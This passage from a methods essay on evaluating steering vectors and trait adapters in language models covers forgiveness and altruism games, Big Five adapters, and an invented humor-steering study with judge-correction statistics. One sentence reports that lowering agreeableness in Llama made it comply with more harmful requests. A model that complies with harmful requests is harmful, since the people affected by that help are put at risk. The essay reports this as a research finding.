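The clearest conflict came from a forgiveness vector. In one game, the model decides how much money to entrust to a player who has betrayed it before. As steering grew stronger, the judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. At high strengths, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious amount, about \$30. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and point out what both could gain. Its choices also became less forgiving in two other games, about costly punishment and choosing a partner.

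The definition of the trait may explain part of this. Sun and Zhang defined forgiveness as "Responses that emphasize giving second chances" and used that definition to guide how they built the vector. A model that talks more about second chances fits the definition regardless of how it allocates money. Their definition of altruism also began with what a response emphasizes but mentioned a cost to the speaker, which may have linked the vector more closely to giving.

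The action isn't a perfect measure of forgiveness either, because someone can forgive a friend who lost their money and still lend them less next time. Researchers could better separate forgiveness from financial caution by asking the model whether it would end a punishment that no longer served a purpose.

All these results come from one small model, and no real money changed hands. GPT-4.1-mini selected the examples for the vectors, rated the replies and extracted the decisions. But extracting a dollar amount leaves little room for bias, so the change in giving is better evidence than the change in ratings.

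### Questionnaires and judged text after training

Self-description and writing agree most closely under a method that trains both. *Persona Cartography* (2026) trained low-rank adapters (small sets of additional weights) to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits. It measured the results with multiple-choice questionnaires and a judge calibrated against a human-validated panel. In Llama 3.1 8B, all ten adapters changed both measures in the intended direction.

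The training material included conversations in which the model acted out the trait and reflections in which it said it had the trait. The results therefore show that training can change self-description and writing together, but not that a change in one causes a change in the other. For most of the other models, the researchers mainly measured the traits with questionnaires, so there is less evidence that the agreement holds more widely.

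They also tested behavior that the questionnaires don't cover. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests. This is the expected result if agreeableness means concern for others, but not if it means compliance, and their definition included both. Researchers would have to choose a definition before seeing the result.

The researchers also trained a control adapter in the same way as the others, but with instructions not to change any of the five traits. It made the model apologize more often when the model had been right and the user wrong, by almost as much as the adapter that raised agreeableness. The extra apologies with the agreeableness adapter therefore probably came mostly from the training procedure, but without the control they would have looked like a result of agreeableness.

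### Prompted personas and steering vectors

Han and colleagues tested only prompted personas, so their results may not apply to steering vectors. A persona prompt describes the character the model should play, and the items in a questionnaire then cover that character almost directly, so the model can answer by repeating the description. A steering vector adds no description to the prompt, though it could still make certain self-descriptions more likely.

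The game study suggests that this difference isn't the whole explanation. Sun and Zhang's prompts encouraging altruism also increased giving in the Dictator Game. A prompt can evidently change an action when the action nearly matches the instruction. Giving away money is much closer to "be altruistic" than agreeing with a stranger about a moral dilemma is to "be agreeable".

Frising and Balcells found that additional context in the prompt, such as a character description, could easily override their vectors. A vector that works on a bare question might therefore do little in a product whose prompt already describes an assistant's character. A fair comparison of prompts and vectors would require building one of each for the same trait and testing both with the same questionnaires, writing tasks and games, which none of these studies did.

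### Behavior as the criterion

Actions alone are a fairly good measure of generosity, since a model that praises giving but keeps the money isn't generous in any useful sense. They are a worse measure of agreeableness, which also includes how someone speaks. If a steered model turns down a request more kindly than before, it may have become more agreeable even though its decision is the same.

For humor and creativity, the writing is the behavior. If a steered model's wedding toasts get more laughs, researchers don't need a separate test of its actions to confirm the change. A questionnaire in which the model calls itself witty would add very little. Choosing the funnier of two captions measures the ability to recognize humor, which is a different skill, since many people who can recognize a good joke can't write one.

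## Designing a steering study that can detect a change in the trait

Humor shows in what a model writes, so a study of humor has to have the model write and then test whether people find the results funny. Suppose a team adds a humor vector to a model's activations to make its everyday advice funnier. The numbers for this study are invented.

### A narrow claim and a measure kept out of tuning

The team starts with a falsifiable claim: at a steering strength of 4, this model's answers to household questions amuse adult users more than its unsteered answers do. "The model is funnier" wouldn't specify the task or the audience, so the team could choose them after seeing where the scores rose. The team also decides that a gain of less than 4 points on a 100-point amusement scale wouldn't matter.

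Next, the study compares steered and unsteered answers to some practice questions and lists the likely markers, which here are exclamation marks, emoji, openings such as "Buckle up" and extra length. The list has to be final before anyone rates the test answers. Any marker noticed later has to be tested on new texts.

A judge helps the team build the vector and choose its strength, but the team doesn't use the audience's ratings for either. If the ratings are disappointing and the team tries a strength of 6 in response, it has used those ratings for tuning, so the final test needs new questions and new raters.

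Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for evaluating steering in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They asked for tests that resemble the intended use, attention to the probabilities the model assigns to text, scores that allow comparisons between behaviors, and an informative baseline. Their method takes a prompt with two prewritten continuations, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't, and measures how steering changes the likelihood of each. A vector for short-sighted choices made both kinds of continuation less likely, but a score based only on the gap between them would have counted this as a success, because the likelihood of the far-sighted ones fell further.

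Separate likelihoods are a useful addition, but they can't replace ratings of what the model writes. None of the four requirements covers whether the score reflects the trait, and SteerScope, the later set of 15 measures, mainly added ones for side effects. The marker edits below check this.

### Four arms and a fifth set of answers

Raters read answers from four arms, without labels and in random order:

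- the unsteered model
- the steered model
- the unsteered model with a prompt that asks it to be funny
- the unsteered model, with the markers added by an editor

They also read a fifth set, the steered answers with the markers removed.

The markers added to each edited answer should match those in the steered answer to the same question. If the steered answer about kettles has six exclamation marks, an emoji and 30 extra words, the edited answer should have the same number of each, and the extra words must be dull. The team should try about as many prompts for the prompted arm as it tried settings of the vector. Random vectors can stay in the tuning stage, where scoring them with the judge takes little effort.

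Suppose that readers give the unsteered answers an average of 30. The other averages could form several patterns:

| Unsteered | Unsteered, markers added | Steered | Steered, markers removed | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 30 | 30 | 34 | 34 | The jokes improved |
| 30 | 34 | 34 | 30 | The markers produced the gain |
| 30 | 32 | 34 | 32 | Jokes and markers each produced about half |
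| 30 | 30 | 34 | 30 | The jokes need their markers, or the editing damaged them |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | Readers noticed no gain, whatever the judge reported |

In the second row, the steered answers do amuse these readers more. The team can still claim that, but not that the model tells better jokes. The third row would be hard to distinguish from its neighbors unless the margins of error were well below 2 points.

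The prompted arm tests whether prompting works as well as steering. If the prompted answers also average 34 and are just as helpful, the vector may have a real effect but be unnecessary. To compare helpfulness, raters should say whether they could follow the advice, as well as how much it amused them.

Having the judge score the edited answers can also show why it disagrees with people. Suppose adding markers raises the judge's average score by 8 points but doesn't change the readers' average. If steering raises the judge's average by 12 points and the readers' by 4, the markers are enough to explain the full 8-point difference.

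### When removing a marker spoils the joke

Some jokes depend on their punctuation. Any humor in "You have descaled a kettle!!!" comes from the exclamation marks, which treat a chore as a triumph. Removing them removes the joke, so a lower rating afterward doesn't show that the steered model had learned only punctuation.

Editing can also make an answer read worse. Deleting an opening may leave an abrupt start, and shortening a sentence may remove the pause before the punch line. To measure this effect, the editor can make a similar number of changes to another copy of each steered answer while leaving its jokes and markers alone, for example by changing "rinse it twice" to "rinse it two times". If these control edits lower the ratings as much as removing the markers does, careless editing probably caused the drop.

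If ratings fall only when the markers are removed, the arm with added markers helps to explain why. If the markers amuse people in plain answers, they probably also amuse people in steered ones. If they amuse people only alongside a joke, they are part of its delivery. The team could also remove the markers from 50 jokes by human comedy writers. If the ratings of those jokes fall by 3 points, a 3-point fall for the steered answers is no reason to think that steering added only markers.

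### Correcting the judge separately in each arm

People can't rate everything, so the judge scores 5,000 answers per arm and people rate a random sample of 100 others, which the judge scores too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a way to combine the two. For one arm, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)$$

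The first term is the judge's average score on the $N$ answers that people did not rate. The second is the average amount by which the judge's score $f(x_i)$ exceeds the human score $y_i$ on the $n$ answers that both rated. Subtracting this second term removes the judge's average error, whatever its cause, provided that people rated a random sample of the same kind of text.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
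|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge's average | 31 | 43 | +12 |
| Judge's average error | +1 | +9 | +8 |
| Corrected average | 30 | 34 | +4 |

Two-thirds of the reported gain came from the judge's error. A team that checked the judge only on unsteered answers would have subtracted 1 from both averages and still reported a gain of 12. Pooling the rated answers from both arms would also leave the difference at 12, because the team would subtract the same average error of 5 from each arm.

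Sharing a correction can even make matters worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large judging each answer right or wrong. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The results were as follows:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
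| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate prediction-powered corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction divides the raw gap by the judge's accuracy, measured as the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. This was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so one correction couldn't suit both. Separate corrections got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, and their interval missed the true value. When a judge is this poor, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than picking the method that gives the most favorable result.

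Some corrections can carry over to new text. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a corrected estimate that stays unbiased when the text changes, under an assumption about the judge that it calls mild and realistic. Fiedler explains that the judge's verdict must depend only on whether the answer is really correct. For humor, the equivalent would be a judge that responds only to how funny an answer is. Steering is likely to violate this assumption by adding markers that the judge rewards. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) similarly warns that calibration may not protect groups missing from the human-rated data. For example, if none of the answers people rate contain emoji, their ratings can't show how the judge treats emoji.

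Collecting more judge scores can't replace the correction, because an uncorrected interval only gets narrower around the wrong value. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge's bias was substantial, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

### How many answers people have to rate

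The corrected gain of 4 points is still uncertain, because 100 rated answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's error in each arm. Suppose that the difference between the judge's score and people's score varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% margin of error from the rated samples alone is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{100}+\frac{15^2}{100}} \approx 4.2$$

The interval for the gain therefore runs from about −0.2 to 8.2, so the data are compatible with no gain. The judge's 5,000 other scores per arm add hardly any uncertainty. If their standard deviation is 20, the margin still rounds to 4.2.

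For a margin of 2 points, the number of rated answers per arm has to be

$$n = \frac{2 \times 15^2 \times 1.96^2}{2^2} \approx 430$$

Without the judge, the team would need about 620 rated answers per arm to reach the same margin, if people's average scores have a standard deviation of 18. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the method that multiplies the judge's scores by a weight $\lambda$. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. Here the best weight is about 0.62, which reduces the requirement to roughly 325 rated answers per arm.

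With the best weight and plenty of judge scores, using the judge reduces the number of human-rated answers needed by a fraction $r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between judge scores and human ratings within one arm. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the number by about half, but a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. A high correlation across many different models does not predict this reduction.

The standard deviation of 15 also depends on how many people rate each answer. Suppose that it comes from six ratings per answer, and that single ratings vary around the shared opinion with a standard deviation of 25. The judge's own errors then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2-25^2/6} \approx 11$, and the team has these options for a 2-point margin without weighting the judge:

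| Ratings per answer | Answers per arm | Total ratings per arm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 630 | 1,900 |
| 6 | 430 | 2,600 |
| 12 | 330 | 4,000 |

Answers are easy to generate, so it is most efficient to collect one rating for each of many answers. Several ratings per answer make more sense when an editor must prepare each text by hand, or when the team wants to measure how well raters agree. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such studies.

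### Treating both raters and texts as samples

These sample sizes account for random variation between answers, but not between the people who rate them. Some people enjoy jokes in advice about cleaning a kettle, and others want only the instructions. If the effect of steering varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of ten adds a standard error of $10/\sqrt{10} = 3.2$ points to the estimated gain, which is more than the 2.1 points from rating only 100 answers per arm.

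Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, showed that an analysis can be badly biased if it ignores the sampling of either the participants or the material they respond to. For the humor study, these are the raters and the questions. Each rater sees one answer to every question, steered for half of the questions and unsteered for the rest, and different raters get different halves. With $p$ raters and $q$ questions, the formula for this design in their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), amounts to

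$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_p^2}{p}+\frac{s_q^2}{q}+\frac{4\sigma^2}{pq}$$

where $s_p$ is how much the effect of steering varies between people, $s_q$ is how much it varies between questions, and $\sigma$ is the remaining variation in single ratings. With $s_p = 10$, $s_q = 20$ and $\sigma = 25$, human ratings alone give these margins:

| Raters | Questions | 95% margin, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|
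| 30 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 300 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 8.8 |
| 30 | 200 | 4.7 |

A study with 300 raters and 20 questions produces 6,000 ratings, the same number as one with 30 raters and 200 questions, but the larger set of questions cuts the margin almost in half.

A t-test on each person's average ratings in each arm would leave out the variation between questions, much as the CreativityNeuro tests left out the variation between texts. With 30 raters and 20 questions, it would put the standard error at 2.7 instead of 5.2 and find a significant difference about 30% of the time when steering had no effect on average. A mixed model avoids the problem by estimating both sources of variation together. In the statistical language R, the model is

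`score ~ arm + (arm | rater) + (arm | question)`

The first "arm" is the average effect of steering. The terms in brackets let the baseline and the effect differ between raters and between questions. Judd and colleagues warn against analyzing shared material as if each participant had a separate set. Doing so has the same effect as the t-test.

Rating answers to all 200 questions would exhaust a rater, so each person can rate answers to a random 30. Each rater should still see several steered answers, because a joke becomes less funny when the model repeats it. A replication needs new questions as well as new raters. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this for psychology, and adds that the new set of stimuli often has to be larger than the original.

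### When a judge can replace a person

A team that plans many such studies may want to stop paying raters. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checks whether a judge represents a group of raters at least as well as one of its members does:

1. At least three people and the judge score the same 50 to 100 texts.
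2. The researchers set one person aside. For each text, they check whether that person or the judge comes closer to the remaining people's scores.
3. They compute how often the judge does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge.
4. They test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
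5. They repeat this for every person and adjust for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose two people score a joke 60 and 50, the person set aside scores it 20, and the judge scores it 45. The judge is closer to the first two people, so it wins on that joke.

This is a fair way to decide whether a judge can stand in for one more rater, but a judge can pass and still get the effect of steering wrong. In the invented study, the judge overrates steered answers by 9 points on average, and its other errors have a standard deviation of 11. Its typical error is therefore $\sqrt{9^2+11^2} \approx 14$ points, compared with 25 for a single person. The judge could easily pass in both arms and still give a gain of 12 points when the true gain is 4. Averaging removes most of the error in people's ratings but not the judge's 9-point bias, so the judge's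 scores need the correction in each arm even if it passes.

The test can also be too easy to pass when most texts deserve the same score. In one dataset of summaries, people gave 89% of them the top mark for consistency. A small Mistral model also gave mostly top marks and passed the test for consistency, although its scores barely correlated with people's. Unsteered household advice could cause the same problem, since a judge that called every answer unfunny would usually be right. Calderon and colleagues suggest an adjustment for lopsided scores. They also recommend testing each setting separately, which here means testing humor separately from coherence, and steered answers separately from unsteered ones.

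The original test works best when the same few people rate every text, which rules out a study where each person sees 30 answers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%.

Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings (35.3%), and in 47.3% when each judge used its best prompting method. None passed on a dataset about persuasion. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations even a judge answering at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. Single ratings of humor, with a reliability of perhaps 0.25, are close to the 0.2 minimum.

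### Matching the claim to the evidence

Stronger claims need more of the design:

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Steering raises this judge's score | Steered and unsteered answers to questions not used in tuning |
| Steered answers amuse users more | Users' ratings, or judge scores corrected in each arm, with raters and questions treated as samples |
| The gain doesn't come from the listed markers | The same, plus answers with markers added and removed, and control edits |
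| Steering works better than prompting | The same ratings for answers from a well-tuned prompt, including ratings of helpfulness |
| The model is funnier in general | Gains in users' ratings on several kinds of writing not used in tuning, such as toasts and stories |

The full study would cost about $5,800 if a rating costs $0.30 and an editor earns $20 an hour. The unsteered, steered and prompted arms each need 430 answers with six ratings per answer. The three edited sets can be smaller because each edited answer shares its content with an original. If the effect of an edit varies between answers with a standard deviation of 8 points, 260 answers per set give a 2-point margin. The study also needs 430 wedding toasts from each of the steered and unsteered models to check for carry-over, which brings the total to 17,580 ratings from about 590 people. Editing takes 26 hours at two minutes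 per answer. After allowing for differences between raters, the margin for the main claim is about 2.4 points, and the study would detect a true gain of 4 points about 90% of the time.

A cheaper version costs about $400. The team asks 450 questions and limits every answer to 60 words, so that length can't differ much. People rate unsteered answers, steered answers, and unsteered answers to which a script has added exclamation marks, emoji and playful openings. Each answer gets one rating, and 135 people rate ten answers each. This version omits the prompted arm, the answers with markers removed and the toasts. It would detect a gain of 6 points about 80% of the time, but a gain of 4 only about half the time, so a null result would be weak evidence against a modest improvement.
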